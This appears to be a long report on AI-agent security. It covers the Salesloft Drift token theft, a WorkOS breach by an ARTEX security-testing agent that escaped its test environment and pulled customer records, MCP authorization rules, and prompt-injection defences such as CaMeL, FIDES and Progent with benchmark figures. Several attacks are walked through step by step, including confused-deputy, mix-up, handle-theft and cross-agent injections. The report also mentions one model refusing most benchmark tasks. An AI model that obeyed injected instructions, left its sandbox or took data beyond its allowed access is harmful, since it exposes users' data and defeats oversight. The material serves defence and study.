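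PagerDuty's *Salesloft Drift Data Breach* (2025) records that Salesloft told PagerDuty of a "security issue" on 20 August but didn't describe an attack until 23 August. Workday also learned of the problem on 23 August, then disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens.

The first revocation also missed some of the stolen tokens. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

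Salesloft later replaced the client keys Drift used for its OAuth connections, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could not cancel these keys, so those customers had to cancel them in each service.

The response also disrupted customers' work. On 28 August Salesforce cut off Drift and then Salesloft's other products, which it reconnected on 7 September. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

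Other companies that store tokens for their customers face the same danger. *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, describes a June 2026 breach at Klue, a sales intelligence company. The breach gave attackers access to customers' data in Salesforce, HubSpot and other connected services, and they used the data for extortion.

### The WorkOS sales tool

WorkOS's sales and customer-facing staff looked up accounts in an internal application that combined records from the company's customer database, support system and communication tools. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first confirmed unauthorised access to 25 October. On 30 October the agent retrieved records in bulk. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS traced it to the application and removed public access that day.

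After WorkOS published its first bulletin on 2 November, a security researcher contacted the company and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running cybersecurity tests with ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems, and the agent had left its test environment. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs. The match is good evidence that the researcher was responsible, but WorkOS has only the researcher's word that the data was deleted and never shared.

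The exposed records included:

- names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and employers
- customers' account histories and information about sales
- summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations, with some end users' email addresses
- information about how customers used WorkOS products

WorkOS has not published the number of affected customers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) says at least 3,000 companies use WorkOS's services. WorkOS's first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), reports no evidence that the agent reached application data or the live services customers depend on. The records could still help a criminal write a more convincing fraudulent email by mentioning a real support conversation.

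Before the researcher came forward, the incident looked like a criminal attack. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported it as one of several recent breaches, at a time when hackers were stealing AI access tokens and using AI to automate attacks. WorkOS could not have known from the requests alone that nobody had intended them.

### The four gaps and the repairs

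WorkOS names four gaps in the tool's protection:

1. Anyone on the internet who found the tool's API, the interface through which programs use it, could send it requests.
2. The API accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for use on their own machines.
3. The API had no rate limit, so the agent could make requests as fast as it liked once it had logged in.
4. Monitoring missed the first access on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed the bulk retrieval only after it had ended.

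Closing either of the first two gaps would probably have kept the agent out. A rate limit or better monitoring could only have reduced the number of records it took. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools, but not this one, to a platform with stronger protections. The tool was exposed in much the same way as the tool servers that Censys found accepting requests without a login.

WorkOS removed the weak credential and replaced the tool's credentials for connected services on 30 and 31 October. It also blocked internet access to every internal tool it had built. According to Bot Mutiny, the company is still moving its remaining tools to the newer platform, adding alerts for unusual access, and adding controls to keep development credentials out of live systems.

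On 3 November WorkOS also began regularly testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX. This seems sensible, because attackers use the framework too. Bot Mutiny cites a CrowdStrike report that a China-linked group had used it in a campaign against about 200 organisations.

### Shorter token life

Salesloft had long-lived access to many other companies' data, while WorkOS kept its own customers' records in a tool with broad access and very little protection. These are different weaknesses, so the same safeguard could help one company much more than the other.

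Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to shorten their Salesforce session timeouts. This limits how long a stolen access token works, but a thief who can also use the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. Some services therefore accept each refresh token only once. If Drift and the attackers had both sent the same refresh token to such a service, it could have cancelled the connection. An attacker whose access token worked for an hour could still copy thousands of records in that time.

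At WorkOS, an expiry date alone would have helped little, because an agent that could log in with a predictable credential could log in again. The company would have needed to issue short-lived tokens only to employees who had signed in properly.

### Binding a token to its holder

An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who presents it. A service can instead bind a token to its holder by requiring each request to carry proof of a secret key that only the holder has. A thief who copies the token without the key can't use it. (MCP's authorization rules address a related matter, which server a token is for.)

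A simpler check is to accept a token only from its holder's network addresses. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses. Of the 20 malicious addresses that Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If customers had restricted Drift's tokens to the known addresses, Salesforce would have refused requests from the malicious ones. Clari now recommends this kind of restriction to its customers.

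However, the attackers had also been inside Drift's AWS systems. They might have sent their queries from there, or stolen a secret key stored beside the tokens. Storing the key in hardware that can't export it would have forced them to keep working inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing them.

Binding would have helped WorkOS more. If the tool had required a key stored on an employee's computer, a predictable credential would not have been enough to log in.

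### Limits for each customer

Salesloft could have stored each customer's tokens separately, with different encryption keys, so that one theft wouldn't expose them all. This works only if an attacker can't reach all the keys through the same system. Customers could also have given Drift narrower permissions. A company that used it only to book sales meetings probably had no reason to let it read support cases.

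A daily cap on the records Drift could read would have reduced the loss further. Suppose attackers want 10,000 support cases from each of 700 customers, or 7 million in total. If Salesforce lets Drift read only 200 cases a day for each customer, the attackers can take at most 2,200 from each in the 11 days from 8 to 18 August. That is still about 1.5 million cases across all 700, because the stolen tokens cover so many customers.

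WorkOS could have restricted each employee to the accounts they handled. If a salesperson looked after 50 of 3,000 customers, someone who stole their login could see less than 2% of the accounts. This requires each person to have their own login, since a shared credential doesn't identify which employee is using the tool.

### Alerts for unusual volume

An application that normally reads a few contacts at a time should attract attention when it starts exporting thousands of support cases. Salesforce reports that its security teams detected unusual activity, but the attackers had been taking data for up to 12 days before the revocation. Salesforce could notice the pattern more easily than any single customer because it could compare Drift's behaviour across all of them. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs, so customers could still investigate.

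At WorkOS, an alert on 30 October might have interrupted the bulk retrieval, and a rate limit would have made the alert more useful. If the tool holds one record for each of 3,000 customers, an agent making 10 requests a second can copy them all in 5 minutes, probably before anyone reads the alert. With a limit of 60 requests an hour, copying them takes 50 hours.

A volume alert would probably have missed the first access on 25 October if it involved only a few requests. An alert for any login from an unfamiliar address could have caught both that access and the use of Drift's tokens through Tor.

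### Why injection defences would have stopped neither

The attackers in the Drift breach used stolen tokens to send requests directly to Salesforce, bypassing the chat agent. The requests would therefore have succeeded even if the model had resisted every prompt injection, a filter had checked the agent's context, and the host had asked users to approve its calls.

WorkOS's sales tool was an ordinary application that answered requests from anyone with an accepted credential. The AI agent was making the requests, and the researcher controlled its safeguards. WorkOS could not rely on a stranger's test environment to protect its customers' records, but it could have kept the tool off the internet and required a proper login.

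## MCP's authorization rules from 2024 to 2026

WorkOS's sales tool accepted a credential that should never have worked outside a developer's machine. Tool servers also need rules about which credentials to accept, but the Model Context Protocol had none when Anthropic released it in November 2024. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users at first downloaded servers and ran them on their own computers. Rules became more important as companies began offering remote servers, which anyone on the internet could try to call.

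The project has revised the specification four times since then, and each revision changed the rules:

| Version | Main change to authorization | Attack it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | None |
| March 2025 | Login through OAuth 2.1 | A stranger calls a remote server |
| June 2025 | Each token works at one server | A malicious server uses a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents, and permissions requested as needed | A fake client poses as a known one, or a thief steals a token with broad permissions |
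| July 2026 | Issuer checks, and no more sessions | A client sends a login code to the attacker |

The rules cover only servers that clients reach over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells local servers to take their credentials from the computer they run on, so the rules would not have applied to postmark-mcp.

### How a client gets a token

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains how MCP uses OAuth, the standard behind Drift's tokens. In its example, a user asks an assistant for a board presentation from the company's file store, a remote tool server that the assistant has never contacted. A separate authorization server signs users in and issues tokens.

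Under the July 2026 rules, the process works like this:

1. The client sends the file store a request without a token. The file store refuses and points the client to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client looks up the authorization server's web addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
3. The client generates a random secret. It then opens the authorization server's sign-in page in the user's browser, passing along its own client ID, a hash of the secret, the file store's address and the scopes it wants. Scopes are named permissions, such as `files:read`.
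4. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's redirect address with a temporary code.
5. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token.
6. The client repeats its original request with the token, and sends the token with every later request too.

An attacker might intercept the code as it travels through the browser. A protection called PKCE makes the code useless without the secret, which the client sends directly to the authorization server.

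### Tokens that work at one server

In the March 2025 version, tool servers were responsible for signing users in and issuing tokens. The June version moved both jobs to a separate authorization server (Parecki, 2025). A company can therefore use its existing login system, and many tool servers can share it.

Sharing a login system is risky if its tokens don't record which server they are for. Suppose the file store and a weather server both accept such tokens from the company's authorization server, and a user connects an assistant to both. Whoever runs the weather server can send the token it receives to the file store and read the user's files.

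The June 2025 version therefore requires the client to name the server it wants a token for. The authorization server records that name in the token as its audience, and the file store rejects any token with a different audience. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) states that the purpose is to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A malicious server can still obtain a token, but only one that names itself as the audience.

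This works only if all three programs cooperate. The client must always name the server the token is for, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the authorization server adds an audience to the token only if it supports doing so. If it doesn't, the file store must confirm in another way that the token is meant for it or reject the token, though a carelessly written file store might accept the token anyway.

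### Why a server must not pass a token on

The file store may need to call another service, such as a search engine, to answer a request. The easiest way to program this is to forward the user's token to that service. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough.

The search engine could accept the forwarded token only by ignoring the token's audience. Anyone who stole the token could then use it at both services. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that a client could send such a token directly to the search engine and bypass the file store's limits, such as a cap on requests. The search engine's logs might also attribute a request to the wrong program, which would make an attack harder to investigate.

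The file store must instead get its own token from the search engine's authorization server. This is only a partial defence against the confused deputy, although Dissanayaka calls it a direct one. An attacker can still trick the file store into misusing its own token, and the file store may now hold tokens for many users, as Drift did.

### The confused deputy in a proxy server

A tool server that gets its own tokens from another company can fall for a different trick. Consider a proxy server that lets AI assistants use a calendar service. The attack depends on three ordinary features:

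- The proxy has one client ID with the calendar company and uses it for every assistant.
- Any program can register with the proxy automatically by sending a name and a redirect address. This is called dynamic client registration.
- Once a user has approved the proxy, the calendar company saves a cookie in their browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.

The attack then goes as follows:

1. The user connects a genuine assistant to the proxy. The calendar company asks whether the proxy may use the calendar, the user agrees, and the company saves its cookie.
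2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy, giving the attacker's own website as the redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The user clicks the link, and the browser goes to the calendar company with the proxy's usual client ID.
5. The calendar company finds the cookie, skips the approval page and sends the proxy a code.
6. The proxy exchanges this code for a calendar token. It then creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
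7. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and uses the calendar through the proxy, as if they were the user.

The user clicked a link but never approved the attacker's client. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and so has the secret. Checking the token's audience doesn't help either, because the attacker uses the token at the proxy, the server it was issued for.

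The calendar company's cookie shows that the user approved the proxy, but the proxy acts for many clients. MCP therefore requires the proxy to get the user's consent for each client before contacting the calendar company. The proxy keeps a list of the clients each user has approved. The attacker's client isn't on the list, so when the user clicks the link, the proxy stops and shows a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and its redirect address. The attack fails unless the user approves the client.

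The attacker can register under a familiar name, so the best clue on the approval page is the redirect address, which a hurried user may not read. The proxy saves a random value in the browser and uses it to confirm that a login has passed through this page. If a programming mistake makes the proxy save the value before the user approves, an attacker can craft a link that bypasses the page.

### Client metadata documents

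With dynamic registration, a program can choose any name, and the authorization server has to store a record of every program that registers. Some authorization servers don't offer dynamic registration. Under the March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, developers had to build a client ID for these servers into their software or have users type one in.

The November 2025 version recommended client metadata documents instead. The client's ID is a web address, and the document at that address lists the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server reads the document when the client asks for access. An attacker can't add a redirect address to a document on a well-known company's website, which makes posing as that company's assistant harder.

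Even with this change, consent is still needed to guard against the proxy attack, because the attacker can publish a document on their own website. The change also leaves a gap for programs on the user's computer, which often receive their codes at a `localhost` address (one on the same machine). Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious program there can present the genuine assistant's document and collect the code itself. The user sees the genuine assistant's name. The authorization server must display the redirect address and should add a warning if it is on `localhost`, but the user could see the same warning for the genuine assistant, which may also use `localhost`.

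The Model Context Protocol project's release candidate, announced in May 2026, made dynamic registration stricter but did not list it among the features to be retired. The final version in July deprecated it. Dynamic registration still works for older authorization servers, but the project plans to remove it in a future version.

### Requesting permissions as needed

The November 2025 version also let a client start with few permissions and request more later. In the file store example, the assistant has a token with the scope `files:read`. When it tries to save a file, the server returns an error that lists the missing scope, `files:write`. The client requests a token with both scopes from the authorization server, the user approves, and the client retries the save.

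This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, and it can also expose a prompt injection. A user who asks for a summary and then gets a request for permission to delete files has good reason to be suspicious, but the request doesn't include the reason for it.

Under the July 2026 rules, a client requesting a new scope also requests its earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The procedure has no step for giving up a scope. If an agent gains permission to write on Monday and to delete on Tuesday, an injection on Wednesday can use both, even if that day's task only involves reading.

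A badly configured server can also lead clients to request overly broad permissions from the start. If it doesn't specify the scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only basic scopes, but *Security Best Practices* describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake.

### Issuer checks

The main addition to the login process in July 2026 addresses the mix-up attack, which is possible when a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them (Duende Software, 2026). Traditional web applications rarely use several authorization servers, but agents that connect to many tool servers normally do.

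Suppose a user connects an assistant to a malicious tool server. The client opens the attacker's authorization server in the browser, and the attacker redirects the browser to the login page of the user's company. The user signs in, and the company's authorization server sends a code to the client. The client treats the code as a response from the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the code there, along with the PKCE secret. The attacker can then use both to get a token from the company.

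Lauber (2026) proposed the remedy in March. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer, which is the identity of the authorization server it expects a response from. The company's authorization server adds its identity to the response that carries the code. If the two don't match exactly, the client must not send the code to any server.

However, the final text only recommends that authorization servers include their identity in the response. If the company's server leaves it out and the attacker's server has not advertised support for the feature, the client proceeds and the attack works. The May announcement described the check as mandatory for clients, but the final text requires it only when the response includes an identity or the authorization server has advertised that it will include one. The project expects a later version to require authorization servers to include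 their identity.

The July version also forbids clients from using credentials issued by one authorization server with another. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July changes to authorization is a new idea. OAuth developers had dealt with the same problems for years, and MCP has been adopting their solutions.

### State handles after the end of sessions

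Before July 2026, a remote server could give a client a session ID to send with each request. The server could use the ID to track unfinished work, such as a shopping basket, without the ID passing through the model. The July version of MCP removed sessions so that a company running many copies of a server can send each request to any of them.

A server that needs to keep state between calls now creates a handle, such as `basket_id`, and returns it in a tool result. The model includes the handle as an argument in later calls. The Model Context Protocol project found that this works better than a hidden session because the model can pass the handle from one tool to another.

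It also means the handle is now in the model's context, alongside text from strangers. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or insert a handle there can exploit it. Suppose a server uses handles for private workspaces. An injected instruction could make the agent send its handle to the attacker, who could then open the user's workspace. The attacker could also plant the handle of their own workspace in a support ticket, so that the agent saves the user's files there.

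A server can prevent both attacks by storing each workspace under the user's ID as well as its handle, and taking the user's ID from the access token. The IDs then won't match if the attacker presents the user's handle or the user's agent presents the attacker's. ChromaDB's flaw came from skipping this kind of check and treating a unique identifier as proof of permission.

Kale's title is therefore true only of servers that accept a handle without checking who sent it. MCP's rules forbid servers from treating a handle as proof of identity, but only recommend tying it to a user. A server without a login has no verified user ID to check, so it must rely on handles that are hard to guess and soon expire. Even a server that checks who sent a handle can't detect when an injection makes the agent use the wrong one of the user's own handles, such as one for a workspace that the user shares with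 a client.

Kale also argues that security checks must now happen on every request instead of at the start of a session. But the March 2025 version already required clients to send a token with every request, even within a session, so a server that checked the token only once was making a mistake. The end of sessions makes that mistake harder to overlook.

### What the NSA criticised

The NSA published its guidance on MCP in May 2026 and based it on the November 2025 version, so all of its criticisms predate the July revision. The final July text resolves few of them:

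| The NSA's criticism | The final July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | Still optional |
| Clients and servers don't exchange role permissions when they connect | Not in the core rules, though an optional extension covers part of this |
| An approved server can gain new abilities without fresh approval | No new requirement to ask the user |
| Someone who steals a session can impersonate the client | No more sessions, but servers must check handles |
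| Many servers keep poor logs or none | Standard labels for tracing requests, but no duty to keep logs |

MCP makes authorization optional, which suits a public weather server that has no reason to make people log in. Servers that hold valuable data can also leave it out, and most of the live servers in the *Exposed by Design* audit did not use OAuth.

A role is a set of permissions for a particular job, such as reading a database but not deleting from it. Scopes can express this difference, but each server chooses its own. Anthropic describes an extension for companies that lets administrators approve a server once and give employees access through the groups in the company's login system. The extension controls who may use a server, but the NSA also wanted limits on what each person can do with it. A July change helps by putting the tool's name in a header of each request, so a company's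 gateway can block a dangerous tool without reading the rest of the message.

The criticism about fresh approval is still the most serious for ordinary users. The NSA warns that a harmless service could later begin to access sensitive data without anyone reviewing the change. A client can ask the server to notify it when the list of tools changes, but the notification doesn't oblige the host to ask the user for approval again. A malicious server can also fail to send the notification, and a malicious update like the one to postmark-mcp need not change the list at all.

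The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where possible, a hash of the result. The July version standardises the labels that connect records of the same request. An investigator can use them to follow a tool call from the host through the server to any other service it contacts, according to the project's May announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the GitHub attack, good records would have shown the whole sequence of calls. But a server that keeps no logs still complies with the rules. The July version also deprecates MCP's own logging feature in favour of general-purpose tools.

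The NSA also recommends signing messages and giving them expiry times, so that an attacker can't alter them or resend them later. The agency draws partly on advice from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP's top ten list for MCP includes exposed tokens, permissions that grow over time, tool poisoning and missing audit records.

### A valid token and an unwanted call

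The July 2026 rules would not have stopped the Pac-Man attack. The agent's request for a private file would have carried a valid token with the right audience and sufficient scopes. Signing the request would not have helped either, because it came from the user's client.

Dissanayaka explains that OAuth records the user's consent once, when the user approves access, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user did not anticipate.

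According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, Dissanayaka has also suggested that an agent working in the background send a notification to the user's phone before a sensitive action. This would give the owner of the Pac-Man game a chance to refuse, if the notification showed which file the agent was about to access and the owner read it. But asking about every call would make the agent tiresome to use, so the system needs a way to identify suspicious calls. The tool server is poorly suited to this because it receives the token and the call but not the user's original request. The host has all three, so it can compare the call with the request before sending the call to the server.

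## CaMeL and other systems that decide whether a tool call may run

To compare a tool call with the user's request, a host has to separate the user's instructions from text written by third parties. Models do this unreliably, so several research groups use ordinary software outside the model instead. The systems in this section decide whether a particular call may run, while token checks determine who may call a server and server admission determines which servers an agent may use.

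The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL uses two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return. A reading model handles untrusted text, for example by finding an address in an email, but it can't call tools. This division comes from a design that Willison says he proposed in 2023 (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

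In Willison's design, an attacker could trick the reading model into returning the wrong address, and the agent would then send the user's document there. CaMeL prevents this with an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program and tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call based on its contents and the tags. Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't grant access by themselves.

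Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planning model writes a program with these steps:

1. Find the latest meeting notes.
2. Have the reading model extract Bob's email address from them.
3. Have the reading model extract the document's name.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
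5. Email the document to the address.

The planning model writes all five steps before anything opens the notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can change the address or the name but can't add a step. Suppose the company also has two policies. The agent must ask the user before emailing an address that came from the notes, unless the address is in the user's contacts. The recipient must also have permission to read the document.

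| What the notes contain | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bob's usual address and a document he may read | The interpreter sends the email |
| An added instruction to forward the user's inbox | Nothing extra, because the program has no such step |
| An unfamiliar address in place of Bob's | The interpreter asks the user for approval |
| The name of a document Bob may not read | The interpreter blocks the email |
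| The name of the wrong document, which Bob may read | The interpreter sends the wrong document |

In the last case, the policies allow a false value through because they check where a value came from and where it is going but can't check whether it is true. An attacker could use this to send Bob an outdated contract.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its plan provides for, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can still influence which part of the plan runs. If the plan is to email Alice when the notes mention a delay and Carol when they don't, an attacker who can alter the notes can choose which of them gets the email but can't add a third recipient. CaMeL's policies provide a separate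 guarantee about where data may go, which is only as good as the rules the company writes.

CaMeL doesn't try to prevent attacks that only change text, such as a poisoned email that makes a summary wrong.

A program can also leak information without copying it. If it emails a colleague only when someone's salary is above a certain amount, the colleague learns something about the salary from whether the email arrives, even though the email doesn't mention it. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one using an error that the attacker triggered. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python makes such leaks harder to rule out, partly because an error can change which steps run next.

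The trusted information includes the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description like those in MCPTox would reach the planning model, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the resulting plan. The interpreter also can't monitor what a server does after receiving a permitted call, so postmark-mcp could still have copied every email.

CaMeL works less well when an agent must act on what it reads. If the owner of the Pac-Man game asks for a summary of the open issues, the plan needs no access to private repositories, so CaMeL would stop the attack. But if the owner asks the agent to resolve the issues, nobody can write the full plan before reading them.

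### AgentDojo results

AgentDojo is a benchmark that measures agents' security and usefulness on 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. Testers plant instructions in the tool results, then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and none of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They also found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so model fees would be about 2.8 times as high.

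Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models. They adapted AgentDojo for teams, in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. They used no policies on where data could go, so the results measure only the protection of the plan:

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent uses CaMeL | CaMeL extended to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
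| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that also contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as the user's request and emailed the details to an outside address as well as sending them to Julie.

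Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted text became trusted when one agent passed it to another. The same weakness helped the attacker in the Enron test. The extended version sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

This protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Extending CaMeL to the team lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models seem to lose less performance when they must write a program before seeing the data it will process.

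The AgentDojo attacks are now too weak to show how much CaMeL helps the best models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a selection of AgentDojo's original attacks never succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark, and this tendency to refuse may have lowered the success rate of attacks against it.

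In that study, newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The attack success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test was probably small, and CaMeL's 2.5% may represent a single successful attack. CaMeL's low completion rate is still a concern, because Choi and colleagues also found that its strict version prevented much ordinary work.

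Some of this loss comes from checking each call only when the program reaches it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might spend a long time investigating an alert before detecting that its plan has no approval step. Their extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs and gives the planning model the path that breaks the rule, so the model can write a better plan. The method approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

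### FIDES and information-flow labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies the idea to an agent that plans one step at a time.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted and the other lists who may read it. When pieces of data are combined, FIDES combines their labels. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either file is.

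Two policies then use the labels. The first lets an agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The second lets it send data only to people on the data's list of readers. Developers can apply either or both to each tool.

These rules would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to do much, because reading one outside email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the planning model and gives the model a variable name instead. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents, or have a separate model that has no tools summarise the contents into another variable.

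Sometimes the planning model has to know something about the contents. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can limit the separate model to answering yes or no. A policy can let the agent act on this answer because a yes or no can't contain an attacker's instruction. The separate model then extracts the date and the names, which go to the calendar without the planning model reading them. An attacker can still add a false meeting, but can't make the agent do anything else.

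Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no answers. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. Hiding data was not enough by itself, because the planning model could still choose to open a variable and read the attacker's text.

The paper reports that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent that had to obey the same policies, or 16% more with the reasoning model o1. The policies blocked much of the ordinary agent's work. Without them, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, while FIDES with GPT-4o completed 50%. The policies are supposed to block some of the tasks that FIDES failed to complete. For example, many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

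Labels can also cover less obvious ways for data to leave. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* proposes treating links to unapproved websites as public channels, so that confidential data can't go into them. EchoLeak sent its data through an approved Microsoft service, so a company would also have to treat any approved service that fetches outside addresses as a public channel.

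### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) applies least privilege to each task. A list of rules specifies which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules, because no person could write a new set for every request.

In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The starting rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. A separate program, an SMT solver, can prove whether new rules allow anything the old ones did not. The proposed rules do, so they need approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.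 This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.

One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox. Even if the instruction leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the solver detects that the rule would widen the agent's permissions, and it can't take effect without approval. A company can have a person decide on each such proposal, or refuse them all and lose the tasks that need wider permissions. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Progent also lowered the attack success rate on that benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without Progent and 3.9% of the time with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful.

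Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require developers to change how the agent plans. But Progent doesn't track where data came from. A rule that allows messages to one colleague doesn't limit what private information those messages contain unless someone also writes a condition for the text. In the WhatsApp attack, a rule that allows only the correct recipient would block the message to the attacker's number, but the model writing the rule would have to ignore the poisoned tool description.

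### SAMOS and labels for MCP tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, Brown University, 2026) introduces SAMOS, a system that applies information-flow control to MCP without changing the agent. The tool's developer or the company labels each tool rather than each piece of data. One label records whether the tool reads confidential data, and another records whether it writes to a confidential place. All calls pass through a gateway that checks them against the labels and tracks what the session has already accessed.

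Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the Pac-Man attack. Reading the public issues marks the session as public. When the attacker's text leads the agent to request a private repository, the gateway blocks the request because it is a confidential read in a public session. SAMOS should permit work across several private repositories, which the one-repository rule forbids. It would still stop a programmer from reading a public project's issues and then working on private code in the same session. Ntousakis suggests using a separate session and agent for the public material.

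GitHub's file-reading tool can open both public and private files, so one label for the whole tool isn't enough. The tool would have to report the status of each repository, or its developer would have to split it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. People also have to write all the labels by hand, and with only two levels of confidentiality, the payroll and a draft blog post get the same label.

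The four systems get their rules from different places, and their results come from different models and attacks:

| System | Source of the rules | What it enforces | Measured security | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The plan comes from the user's request, and people write the policies | Only planned calls run, and data goes only to permitted places | No successful attacks of the kind it covers | 77%, compared with 84% without it |
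| FIDES | People write the labels and policies | Untrusted data can't trigger important actions, and data goes only to permitted readers | Successful attacks fell from 152 to 0 | 50%, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent |
| Progent | A model writes rules for each task, and wider rules need approval | Only listed tools run, with permitted arguments | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same, according to its developers |
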